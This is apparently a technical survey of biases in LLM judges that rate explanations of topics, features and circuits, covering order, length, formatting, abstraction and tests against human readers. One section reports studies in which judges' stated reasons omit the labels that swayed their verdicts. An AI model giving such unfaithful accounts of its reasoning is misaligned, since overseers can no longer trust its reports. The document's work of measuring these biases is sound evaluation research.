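The 2026 models include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Typed decision models, such as Jev, return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

GPT-4o's 21 flips are not directly comparable with Soumik's score of at most 0.04, because Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of different answers and did not offer a tie. Their result is close to the 17-point rise in GPT-4o's ties on MT-Bench. Order effects have therefore nearly disappeared from recent general-purpose judges, but not from the typed models, which are tempting because they cost far less. Telling judges to ignore the order is also not enough, since every judge in this study received that instruction.

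Three of the typed models also return the first option whenever both have the same probability. An evaluator should record such answers as ties, or the judge will appear biased toward the first position.

### Swapping the order: a worked example

The usual correction for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares feature labels with keyword lists on 100 documents. Labels win in both orders on 55 documents, keywords win in both orders on 15, and on the other 30 the judge picks whichever explanation comes first.

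| Design | Labels' share of wins | Labels' lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Labels always first | 85% | 301 |
| Labels always second | 55% | 35 |
| Both orders, flips count as ties | 70% | 147 |
| Both orders, flips dropped | 79% | 226 |

If the judge saw each pair in only one fixed order, the lead could be 35 or 301 points, depending on the arbitrary choice of order. If half of the flips favoured the explanation shown first and half the one shown second, either order alone would give 70%. The judge would then have no average position bias, but 30 of its verdicts would still depend on the order.

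The last two rows use the same verdicts but measure different things. Counting flips as ties keeps all 100 documents and gives the same result as pooling all 200 verdicts, of which labels win 140. Dropping flips leaves 70 documents and measures how often labels win when the judge has a stable preference. Dropping them makes the lead larger because it removes the documents on which the judge could not separate the two systems. Counting flips as ties therefore seems better when rating systems, as long as the evaluator also reports the flip rate.

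Some of the 30 flips may be noise. If repeating the same prompt changes 10 verdicts, the excess is 20. This excess slightly understates the effect of order, because a random change can cancel one that order caused. Lukassen and colleagues show that if order and chance act independently, the excess equals q(1 − 2r), where q is the share of verdicts that order changes and r is the share that chance changes. Here r is 0.10, so q is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%.

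Swapping can also reduce accuracy. On MT-Bench, where 24% of the human labels are ties, swapping raised agreement between Soumik's judges and people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. But on LLMBar, where each pair has one clearly better answer and one that is only superficially attractive, agreement fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points. This is because a judge that was right in only one order now called a tie, which counted as an error. Ratings should be less affected, because a tie still gives the better system half a win.

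The best strategy for three of the five judges combined swapping the order with asking for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores. With Gemini Flash, it reached 71.0% agreement on MT-Bench, the highest in the study. It also cut Claude's post-swap ties from 33% to 12%, which Soumik attributes to more consistent verdicts. But much of that drop probably came from asking Claude to reason, which had already reduced its ties in a single order from 24% to 4%.

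### Length: extra words or extra content

Soumik's length test pairs answers averaging 64 words with expanded versions averaging 178 words that add no facts. Llama and both Gemini models clearly preferred the longer answers. Claude's score of −0.12 may be due to chance, since the test has only 50 pairs.

A second test compared 25 complete answers, averaging 485 words, with versions cut to about 40% of that length. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A preference for the longer text can therefore be a bias or a correct verdict, depending on what the extra words contain. No strategy reduced length bias in every judge, and asking GPT-4o to reason first moved its length-bias score from −0.04 to +0.26.

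Newer judges penalize padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer with redundant phrases, the five 2026 judges changed 10 to 19 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. Padding the worse answer changed at most 3. An evaluator who assumes that judges favour long explanations could therefore correct in the wrong direction. The penalty may not be a bias, because human readers may also dislike padding, and the researchers warn that such rewrites can change more than the intended property.

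A common correction uses regression. Soumik mentions one version, the length-controlled win rates that Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. For explanation systems, we can add a length term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds(i beats j) = θᵢ − θⱼ + γx

Here x is the number of times the length doubles from j's explanation to i's, and γ is the change in log-odds per doubling. Setting x to 0 predicts the result for explanations of equal length.

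Suppose labels win 70% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.85, and are four times as long as keyword lists, so x = 2. If γ is 0.2, length accounts for 0.4 of the log-odds. The remaining 0.45 corresponds to a win rate of 61%, and the lead falls from 147 to 78 Elo points.

γ doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. If longer sets of labels win because they mention more of a document's themes, the regression counts the value of those themes as an effect of length and subtracts it. The adjusted rating then describes a hypothetical system whose labels are as short as keyword lists. If labels are always at least twice as long as keywords, predicting the result at equal lengths also means extrapolating beyond the data. And if every keyword list has 10 words and every set of labels has 40, γ has no unique value, for the same reason that format preference has none.

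The evaluator can get a safer estimate by padding some explanations without adding content and measuring how the verdicts change. If this filler raises the log-odds by only 0.05 per doubling of length, the correction is 0.1 instead of 0.4, and the lead is 130 points instead of 78. The other 52 points that the ordinary regression removed are more likely to reflect content.

The alternative is to give every system the same number of words. In the table, the lead at 20 words is also invented.

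| Comparison | Labels' lead | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural lengths | 147 | Which output does the judge prefer as users would receive it? |
| Natural lengths, adjusted for filler | 130 | Which would it prefer if empty words had no effect? |
| Natural lengths, adjusted by ordinary regression | 78 | Which would it prefer at equal length, as predicted from other pairs? |
| 20 words each | 40 | Which system makes better use of 20 words? |

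Comparing explanations at their natural lengths suits a choice between finished tools, while equal word budgets suit a display with limited space. If the labels system's lead falls from 147 to 40 points under a budget, the system depends on text beyond the first 20 words, but the drop doesn't show whether that text is useful. Comparisons at natural length also leave out the reader's effort, because extra words take a person time to read but don't burden a model judge in the same way.

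### Formatting: the difference no one can remove

Formatting matters most when the explanations differ in kind. Swapping their order cancels a position effect, and a word budget makes their lengths roughly equal, but formatting can't always be removed. Two chatbot answers can both be converted to plain text with little loss. But converting a keyword list, a sentence and a graph to a common format turns one kind of explanation into another.

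For the formatting test, Soumik took 50 answers in markdown, paired each with the same content in plain prose, and ran every pair in both orders. Four judges strongly preferred markdown. To check whether people share this preference, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs without knowing which side would have the markdown.

| Reader | Share choosing markdown |
|---|---|
| Two people, combined | 57% |
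| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |

The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. This suggests the choice made little difference to them, while four of the judges treated it as important. But the human sample is very small, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 70%. The evidence of bias is strong for both Gemini models and weak for Llama, whose 73% is barely outside that range.

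The preference also depends on the subject. Claude and Gemini Pro chose markdown every time on mathematics questions, but on creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. Lists and headings may improve a technical answer. An evaluator therefore can't use formatting bias measured on congressional bills to correct verdicts on poems.

Asking for reasoning before the verdict reduced Claude's bias score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Even a score of 0.49 corresponds to 186 Elo points. Swapping the order of the answers hardly helped, because it doesn't change their formatting. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same formatting before judging them.

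Removing formatting from explanations works only for decoration. An evaluator can strip bold type, headings and colours from every rendering and introduce each one with the same words. They can then test the remaining layout choices by showing the judge the same content in two layouts, such as ten keywords as a bulleted list and as a comma-separated line, or a circuit described in sentences and with arrows. If the bulleted list scores +0.30 against the line, layout alone adds 108 points to its rating, and a fair report would give ratings for both layouts. The test doesn't measure the judge's preference for sentences over lists, because a sentence also states relations that a list leaves out. A phrase may also be more general than the words it replaces, and judges may prefer that too.

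Lukassen and colleagues did not test formatting, so their results don't show whether 2026 judges still prefer markdown. But they found that these judges are still sensitive to presentation. Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone changed 29 to 38 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 30 for GPT-4o. Not all of this is bias, because such a rewrite can make an answer less clear. Order effects have nearly disappeared, but that is no reason to assume that formatting effects have too.

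When circuits appear as images, evaluators also need to check whether the judge uses the image at all. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 models score single answers about images from 1 to 10, then replaced each image with a black one and measured how far the scores fell as a share of the maximum possible drop. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 91% of that maximum, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 19% and GPT-4.1 mini's by 5%. At 19%, an answer that first scored 10 would still get about 8.3 on average without a visible image. The models scored one answer at a time, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of answer order, but its test is easy to adapt to pairwise comparisons. If an explanation with a circuit diagram wins just as often when the diagram is blank, the judge is probably relying on the accompanying text.

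### How the judge gives its verdict

The format of the verdict can also affect the result. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

To find the cause, the researchers studied five open-weight models and traced two circuits for each task, one for giving a rating and one for choosing a category. The circuits shared components in the middle and later layers, then split into separate parts that produced the answer in the requested format. On a grammar task, for example, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma 3 12B were used for both formats, 9 only for ratings and 5 only for categories. The researchers conclude that the underlying judgment is fairly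 stable and that much of the inconsistency arises when the model turns that judgment into an answer.

This evidence comes from models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and doesn't cover a choice between "first", "second" and "tie", but it is still a reason for evaluators to use one verdict format throughout. They can also repeat a sample of pairs in another format, such as a five-point scale from "first much better" to "second much better", and check whether the winner stays the same.

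A finer rating scale makes a judge more sensitive to how its instruction is worded. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each judge two differently worded versions of the same instruction and measured how far its agreement with itself fell below the level seen when the wording stayed the same. Agreement fell by 18.1 percentage points for ratings from 1 to 5, and by 4.5 points for choosing the better of two chatbot answers. When they reduced the ratings to high and low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points, so much of the instability came from the number of options. Pairwise verdicts therefore look more stable partly because they record only the winner.

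Evaluators should also keep failed answers separate from ties. In the same study, one judge appeared to choose "A" in only 4.5% of cases on one task because the software could not read 43% of its answers.

### Why the judge's reasons are weak evidence

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether bias can be detected by reading the explanations that many judges give for their verdicts. They attached false labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. They measured how much the verdicts changed and how often the explanations mentioned the labels.

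| Judge and task | Shift towards the "new" answer | Reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, creative writing | 71 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o, factual questions | 30 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, factual questions | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B, factual questions | 32 points | 57% |

The shift is the change in how often the judge chose the first answer. Four of the six judges never mentioned the date on factual questions. Gemma and Qwen often did, but the date still influenced them, and on creative writing their rates of mention fell to 0% and 5%. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier study with two judges, found no mention of the labels in any condition. The judges cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

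These judges are older, and the cues were labels rather than position, length or formatting. Newer judges may do better. In one verdict printed by Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions a claim that 90% of people prefer the worse answer, rejects it as irrelevant and picks the better one. But across all the prompts with such claims, the model changed about 6 more verdicts per 100 than would be expected by chance.

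The reasons given in topic judge need the same caution. GPT-4.1 wrote that the feature labels captured the emotional depth of Whitman's poem. It may have chosen them for that reason, or because of a preference for longer explanations or for phrases over lists. Changing the length or layout and asking again would help tell these possibilities apart.

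## Testing whether the judge rewards abstract explanations

A judge may prefer phrases to keyword lists only because phrases are more general. A phrase that sums up ten keywords usually fits more documents than the keywords do. To test this, an evaluator needs a measure of how abstract an explanation is, and pairs of explanations that differ mainly in abstraction.

### Measuring abstraction

An explanation is more abstract the larger the share p of the corpus that it fits. The same share gives the amount of information the explanation carries about which document it describes:

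information = log₂(1/p) bits

A description that fits one document in 64 carries 6 bits of information about which document it describes. Singling out one poem in the collection of 2,398 that Zheng and colleagues used takes about 11 bits, and the label "literary elements and themes related to poetry" carries almost none because it fits nearly all of them. In a library where one text in 64 is a poem, the same label would carry 6 bits. How abstract a label is therefore depends on the corpus as well as the wording, and a judge that sees one document at a time has to guess what the corpus is.

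People or a second model can estimate p by marking whether the explanation fits each document in a random sample. If it fits 3 of 200, p is 1.5% and the explanation carries about 6 bits. For a circuit, the corpus would be a set of prompts. "The model recalls an intermediate fact" fits any two-step question, while "Dallas activates Texas" fits very few prompts.

Abstraction is easy to confuse with vagueness, length and error. For the bill about school improvement money for outlying areas and Indian education, "legislation" is an abstract description but a clear one, because people would agree on which documents it fits. "Various matters of public importance" is vague, and two people marking the same sample would often disagree about which documents it fits. "Irrigation in western states" is specific and clear but wrong. Any of these descriptions could be lengthened to 20 words and still fit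 the same documents.

An explanation isn't better just because it contains more bits of information. For example, a bill's serial number supplies all 15 bits needed to identify it among the 32,659 bills in the collection, without explaining the bill. A judge can have good reasons to prefer the more abstract of two explanations, so a test has to distinguish those cases from bias.

### Evidence in both directions

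Some evaluation prompts may favor abstract explanations. Topic judge, for example, refers to a document's "general meaning", and "general" could mean either overall or unspecific. The criterion also covers style, and descriptions of style tend to be broad. "Wistful", for instance, fits a great many poems. The reversal on congressional bills is consistent with a preference for abstraction, because the summarized explanations used more general wording. But summarizing also removed stray labels, which could also explain the reversal.

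The prompt for screening circuits in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* explicitly rewards abstraction. One of its five scales is "abstraction beyond surface tokens", and a high score requires that the "core computation is clearly in an abstract concept space". The same paper's instructions for labelling features favour specific names over generic ones. These aims are compatible, because one concerns the computation and the other the wording. But the screening judge's input is mostly wording. Renaming the "Texas" supernode "US state" would make the circuit look more abstract without changing what the model computed.

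Those prompts show only what evaluators request. The closest measurement of how judges behave is in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025). They took 100 questions about research on language processing and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one so that it touched on many aspects without detail. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to go deeper into one aspect at roughly the same length. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, neither had an advantage simply from being rewritten.

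Four reward models, which score answers during the training of language models, chose the vague version about 61% of the time, a lead of 78 Elo points. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as pairwise judges, also favoured vague answers more than people did.

This is good evidence that some judges favor broad answers to technical questions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of abstraction, because the vague answers cover more aspects as well as giving less detail. In the paper's printed example, the vague answer is a list of labelled points and the specific one is continuous prose, so formatting may explain part of the preference. The human verdicts on vagueness also came from three of the researchers, because the questions needed expert knowledge.

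*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the opposite bias, concreteness bias, as favouring answers with specific details, such as numbers, technical terms and cited sources. A judge with this bias may reward the details without checking whether they are true.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured this bias as one of 12 in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. A language model removed concrete detail from the better answer and added it to the worse one, and a stronger model discarded pairs in which the worse answer had become the better one. The researchers then counted how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong on the remaining 362 pairs.

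| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% |
| Prometheus 7B (trained as a judge) | 68.6% |
| Auto-J 13B (trained as a judge) | 75.1% |

Concreteness bias was severe in the old and specially trained judges and almost absent in the strongest general-purpose ones. However, the concrete answer in this test is always the worse one, so a judge that strongly favors abstract answers would score near zero, just as a neutral judge would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 1.7% is therefore compatible with the bias towards vague answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in a group of judges that included it.

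Judges may also prefer answers that exactly match the source text, even when other answers are equally good. This preference would help a list of words copied from a document but not an abstract label. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports this bias. It searched for unlisted biases by having one model read another's mistaken verdicts, name a possible cause, and rewrite wrong answers to exploit it. The evidence is thin because the judges in the search had at most 14 billion parameters, and a candidate counted as a bias if it raised the error rate by any amount.

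All of these studies concern answers to questions or instructions. No published experiment seems to vary only the generality of an explanation of a text, feature or circuit and measure a judge's verdicts.

An analogy from psychology is the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) uses it to explain why many people on Chinese social media find the chatbot DeepSeek's fortune-telling accurate. The readings contain general statements, and users supply the personal details that make them fit. Selective posting also contributes, because startlingly accurate readings are more interesting to share than wrong ones. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) studied the same effect and found that positive fictitious predictions biased people's ratings of validity and usefulness.

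A judge could make a similar mistake by reading "themes of longing and escape" beside a poem and filling in who longs for what. But these studies had people judge statements about themselves, so we can use them to decide what to test, but not to estimate how large the effect would be for a model judge.

### The same content at three levels

The most direct test is to show the judge descriptions of one document that are equally long but differ in generality. The three below each describe the school-funding bill in 11 words. All are true, and every bill that fits a narrower description also fits the broader ones. The shares are invented.

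| Level | Description | Share of bills | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Federal school improvement money reserved for outlying areas and Indian education | 1 in 4,096 | 12 bits |
| Middle | Laws on how the federal government divides its money for schools | 1 in 64 | 6 bits |
| Broad | Laws on how the federal government spends money on public programs | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |

The procedure has four steps:

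1. Write such a set for at least 100 documents, and have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test confirm that every description is true.
2. Estimate each description's share of the corpus from a random sample.
3. Have the judge compare the levels in pairs, in both orders, with ties allowed.
4. Repeat step 3 under two criteria that call for opposite answers, such as which description better sets this bill apart from the others, and which would be the better heading for a large group of bills that includes this one.

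The fourth step separates bias from a justified preference. A judge that follows its criterion should switch from the narrow description to the broad one, while a biased judge will be slow to switch.

| Broad beats narrow when the judge must set the bill apart | Broad beats narrow when the judge must choose a heading | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | The judge follows the criterion |
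| 60% | 95% | The judge leans towards abstraction |
| 5% | 40% | The judge leans towards detail |

The evaluator should then run the test with the criterion from the actual tournament. If that criterion is "general meaning", neither level of abstraction is clearly right, so a 70% win rate for the broad version doesn't prove bias, but it does amount to a 147-point Elo advantage in that tournament. Whether broad explanations should have any advantage depends on the reader's task, such as picking out the right document among distractors.

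### Borrowed and constant explanations

Another test pairs a document's own explanation with one written for a different document, at the same length and level of abstraction. This shows whether the judge checks that an explanation fits the document. The judge should prefer the document's own explanation less often when both are abstract, because a broad explanation is often true of other documents too.

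If each description fits one document in 64, a description borrowed from another document will fit by chance 1.6% of the time. A judge that calls a tie in those cases and otherwise picks the right description will give the document's own description a 99% win rate, counting ties as half-wins. If each description fits one document in four, the win rate will be 87.5%. A judge that gives only 60% with these broader descriptions is reading them too charitably and accepting many that don't fit, as the Barnum effect would predict.

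The evaluator can also test a whole system by shuffling its explanations among the documents and entering the shuffled version in the tournament, as with the shuffled-label control in activation scoring. If the system's rating barely drops, its explanations were winning for reasons unrelated to the document. This can happen with an unbiased judge if the corpus is so uniform that most explanations fit most documents, which the estimates of p would reveal.

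The third test enters a single generic explanation as a competitor and shows it to the judge for every text. For a collection of poems, it might be "feelings about love, nature and the passage of time". Because the explanation doesn't depend on the poem, its rating is the level a system can reach without reading anything. With eight systems and 100 verdicts per pair, a ninth competitor adds 800 verdicts to the original 2,800. Two or three different generic explanations are better than one, in case one happens to suit the corpus.

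A good result for the constant isn't enough to prove bias, because a true platitude should beat a specific explanation that is wrong. Imagine that the constant wins 40 of 100 comparisons with a keyword system, and that a human check finds the keywords wrong for 30 of the poems. The 40 wins could fall in very different places:

| | Constant wins where keywords are wrong (30 poems) | Constant wins where keywords are right (70 poems) |
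|---|---|---|
| Mostly justified | 28 | 12 (17%) |
| Biased towards generality | 12 | 28 (40%) |

The constant would get the same rating in both rows. In the first row, the judge mostly penalizes errors. In the second, accuracy doesn't affect its choices, and it picks a platitude over a correct explanation 40% of the time.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, developed similar checks for native scores. Their example is a neuron that activates on pictures of pets, with a test set of six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the pictures activating the neuron that fit a label. Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that do both divided by the number that do at least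 one.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as the correct label, "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet". Only IoU scores "pet" above all three alternatives.

The missing-labels test checks whether a metric penalises labels that are too narrow. It takes a record of which inputs fit the correct label, removes about half of the fitting inputs at random, and recomputes the score. The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad by randomly marking more inputs as fitting, until there are about twice as many. A sound metric's score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues counted only falls of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed a metric if its score fell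 for over 90% of neurons, both in real models and in idealised simulations.

Five of 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). The table gives results on real neurons for some of the 18.

| Metric | Score fell when the label was too narrow | Score fell when the label was too broad |
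|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% of neurons | 99.9% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, half the sample from the strongest activations | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 passages, and a label fits those 10 plus 10 others. Balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the label still excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive passages, while the F1 score falls from 1 to 0.67. Features from sparse autoencoders are often this rare.

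Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores for feature labels as balanced accuracy, and some compute simulation scores on samples that overrepresent strong activations. These scores hardly penalise a label for being twice as broad as the feature. If a judge also favours broad labels, it will agree with these scores, and an evaluator could mistake that agreement for confirmation.

A metric must pass both tests to be reliable, but passing them is not enough. The researchers also replaced the random additions, which may seem artificial, with real broader categories, and the results were essentially the same. On neurons whose true concept was known, correlation was the best metric for ranking correct labels above incorrect ones.

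### Adapting the tests to a pairwise judge

In the adapted test, the judge compares the accurate description directly with an altered one, because a pairwise judge gives no individual score that could drop when the description is altered. For example, if a topic covers exactly the poems about the sea, the altered description could be "shipwrecks", which fits half of those poems and no others, or "the natural world", which fits all of them and an equal number outside the topic.

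Topic judge shows the judge one document, to which the model has already assigned the topic. "The natural world" fits every such poem as well as "the sea" does, so a judge that checks only fit would call a tie. It could never penalise the broad description, for the same reason that recall can't. The narrow description fits only half of the poems, so "the sea" would win half of the comparisons against it and tie the rest.

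The remedy is to show the judge several documents, some from inside the topic and some from outside, and ask which description better separates them. With four poems inside the topic and four outside, "the sea" fits all four inside and none outside. "Shipwrecks" fits only two of the four inside, and "the natural world" fits all eight. The last column gives invented results for 100 comparisons using sets of eight like this one.

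| The accurate description's share of wins against | One poem, perfect check of fit | Eight poems, perfect judge | Eight poems, judge under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| the narrow description | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| the broad description | 50% | 100% | 52% |

The accurate description won 52% of comparisons, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the result is no evidence that the judge distinguishes "the sea" from "the natural world". This judge passes the missing-labels test but fails the extra-labels test, because it neither penalizes nor rewards excess breadth. If the accurate description had won only 30%, the judge would be rewarding breadth.

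### Corrections

The easiest correction is to state the level of detail in the criterion. "Which set would better help a reader find this poem among the others in the collection?" leaves less room to reward abstract explanations than "general meaning" does. The prompt should also describe the collection or include a few other documents from it, because otherwise the judge has no basis for treating "themes related to poetry" as uninformative. The new wording may not change the judge's choices, so the evaluator should repeat the three-level test with it.

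Penalising false or irrelevant items, without any other change, makes the bias towards vague explanations worse, because broad statements are rarely false. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour vagueness in this way. The reward for a correct item should therefore increase with how informative it is.

An evaluator is comparing two sets of five labels for a document. All five labels in set A fit the document, but each also fits half of the corpus, so it carries only 1 bit of information. In set B, three labels fit and carry 6 bits each, and two are wrong. If the score is the number of correct labels minus the number of wrong ones, A wins 5 to 1. If the score is the total bits from correct labels minus 4 bits for each wrong one, B wins 10 to 5. A would win again if the penalty were above 6.5 bits, so the evaluator has to set the penalty according to how much harm a false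 label does, and report it. Adding up bits also overstates the information in labels that overlap, such as "flowering plants" and "autumn foliage".

A third option is to collect separate verdicts for coverage (which set includes more of the document's main points) and precision (which set has fewer items that don't belong). The definition of coverage must be strict, or a vague explanation will win on both. For example, "federal spending" should not count as covering Indian education, because nobody could infer that point from it. The evaluator fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each type of verdict, so a system might be rated 1560 for coverage and 1440 for precision. The evaluator still has to weigh the two ratings, but can choose the weights openly instead of leaving them to the judge.

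*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) presents a method for cases where the relevant qualities aren't known in advance. A judge describes in its own words how two items differ and which one is stronger in each respect. A second model call groups these remarks into shared qualities. A statistical model then scores every item on each quality, allowing for position bias and for the judge's tendency to mention some qualities more than others. On 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered all the qualities the researchers had planted.

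Arnaudo and colleagues also use the scores to audit which qualities a judge rewards overall. An evaluator could audit generality the same way, by checking whether explanations that score high on it win more often than their coverage and precision would predict. Judges often omit what influenced their choices, so measuring generality by an explanation's share of the corpus is safer than relying on the judge's remarks.

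Evaluators who train their own judge can also teach it to reject vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to make them vague and trained reward models to keep rejecting them. The rate at which the models chose vague answers fell by about 30 percentage points, and their disagreement with people fell by about 23 points. The same treatment slightly increased disagreement over flattery and list formatting, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. Overcorrection is also a risk when judging explanations, because a judge that has learned to reject every broad description will reject even those that suit their purpose.

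## Checking the judge against human readers

A judge's preference for phrases, length or generality is less of a fault if the people who will use the explanations share it. An evaluator can check whether they do by giving them the same comparisons.

### Topic judge's human study

Zheng and colleagues checked their judge against human readers for two of their eight collections, the Wikipedia articles and the poems. They recruited 68 adults with at least a bachelor's-level education in English, and each participant completed 10 tasks. In each task, the participant read a document, saw the topics that five of the eight models, drawn at random, had assigned to it, and ranked the five from best to worst by the same criterion the judge used. Some tasks showed top features and others showed summaries.

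The researchers split each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to get human Elo ratings for each combination of collection and rendering. The Spearman correlations with GPT-4.1's ratings ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. A recalculation from the published ratings shows that both extremes come from the poems, with 0.95 for top features and 0.76 for summaries. People rated a feature-based model highest in three of the four combinations. On poems with summaries, the word-based BERTopic came first, but its lead was not statistically clear. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the judge is a reliable proxy for human preferences.

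The study did not include the congressional bills, where changing the rendering reversed the ranking, or the Reddit comments, where the judge gave the feature-based models very large leads. The most surprising verdicts have therefore not been checked against human readers. The participants also worked differently from the judge, which saw only two sets of topics at a time and could declare a tie.

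### What a ranking is worth

A ranking of five models contains ten pairs, so 680 rankings yield 6,800 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. If a participant puts A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C. Ten independent verdicts could come out in 1,024 ways, but only 120 of those form a ranking. Because a single ranking can't contain a cycle, this design would hide any inconsistency in how a person compares pairs.

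Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warn that treating such pairs as independent can give inconsistent estimates, which stay wrong however much data the evaluator collects. The risk is probably small here because the participants ranked every item they saw. In that case, according to *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017), simply splitting rankings into pairs works about as well as modelling whole rankings.

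The intervals around the ratings are a bigger problem. Suppose that k equally strong models appear in a ranking. The number of rivals that one of them beats has a variance of (k² − 1)/12. If its k − 1 comparisons were independent, the variance would be (k − 1)/4. The ratio is

[(k² − 1)/12] / [(k − 1)/4] = (k + 1)/3

For five models the ratio is 2, so the ten pairs give about as much information as five independent verdicts. If the tasks were spread evenly, each combination of collection and rendering has 170 rankings, or about 61 verdicts on each pair of models. The standard error of a rating difference would be about 22 Elo points if the verdicts were independent, and 31 points after correcting for the ratio of 2. The error is larger still if one participant's ten rankings reflect the same personal tastes.

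*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) avoids the dependence by using only pairs that have no item in common, but this leaves two of the ten pairs. The Plackett-Luce model wastes less. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three items, with π = e^θ,

P(A > B > C) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + π_C) × π_B / (π_B + π_C)

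*Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) provides software that fits this model, handles ties and rankings of only some items, and computes standard errors. The evaluator should still resample whole participants, because the basic model treats one person's rankings as independent.

### How rank agreement can hide a format bias

A correlation over eight systems is very imprecise. The usual approximation transforms the correlation and adds a margin that depends on the number of systems:

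atanh(0.76) ± 1.96/√(8 − 3) = 0.996 ± 0.877

Transforming back gives a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.95. The interval is rough, because the formula was designed for ordinary correlations and treats the eight systems as a random sample. But it means 0.76 is compatible with anything from hardly any agreement to almost perfect agreement.

Even a precise correlation could miss a format bias. Suppose a judge copied the human ratings for Wikipedia articles with top features but added 100 points to every feature-based model. Among those models, only BERTopic's would change place, rising from fifth to third, and the correlation with the human ranking would still be 0.93. Adding 1,000 points would give the same correlation, because the three feature-based models would already hold the top three places after adding 100.

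Matched pairs are more informative. Zheng and colleagues don't report the format gap for people, but we can calculate it from their two tables of ratings. The table below gives the average lead, in Elo points, of the three feature-based models over their word-based counterparts.

| Rendering and collection | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Top features, Wikipedia | 85 | 132 |
| Top features, poems | 136 | 94 |
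| **Top features, average** | **111** | **113** |
| Summaries, Wikipedia | 96 | 56 |
| Summaries, poems | 78 | 41 |
| **Summaries, average** | **87** | **48** |

With top features, the judge's average and the human average are almost equal, but only because two differences cancel out. The judge favoured the feature-based models less than people did on Wikipedia articles and more than people did on poems. The difference on poems may be a matter of scale, since the judge's ratings there have a standard deviation of 165 points, compared with 89 for the human ratings, which makes most of the gaps between its ratings larger.

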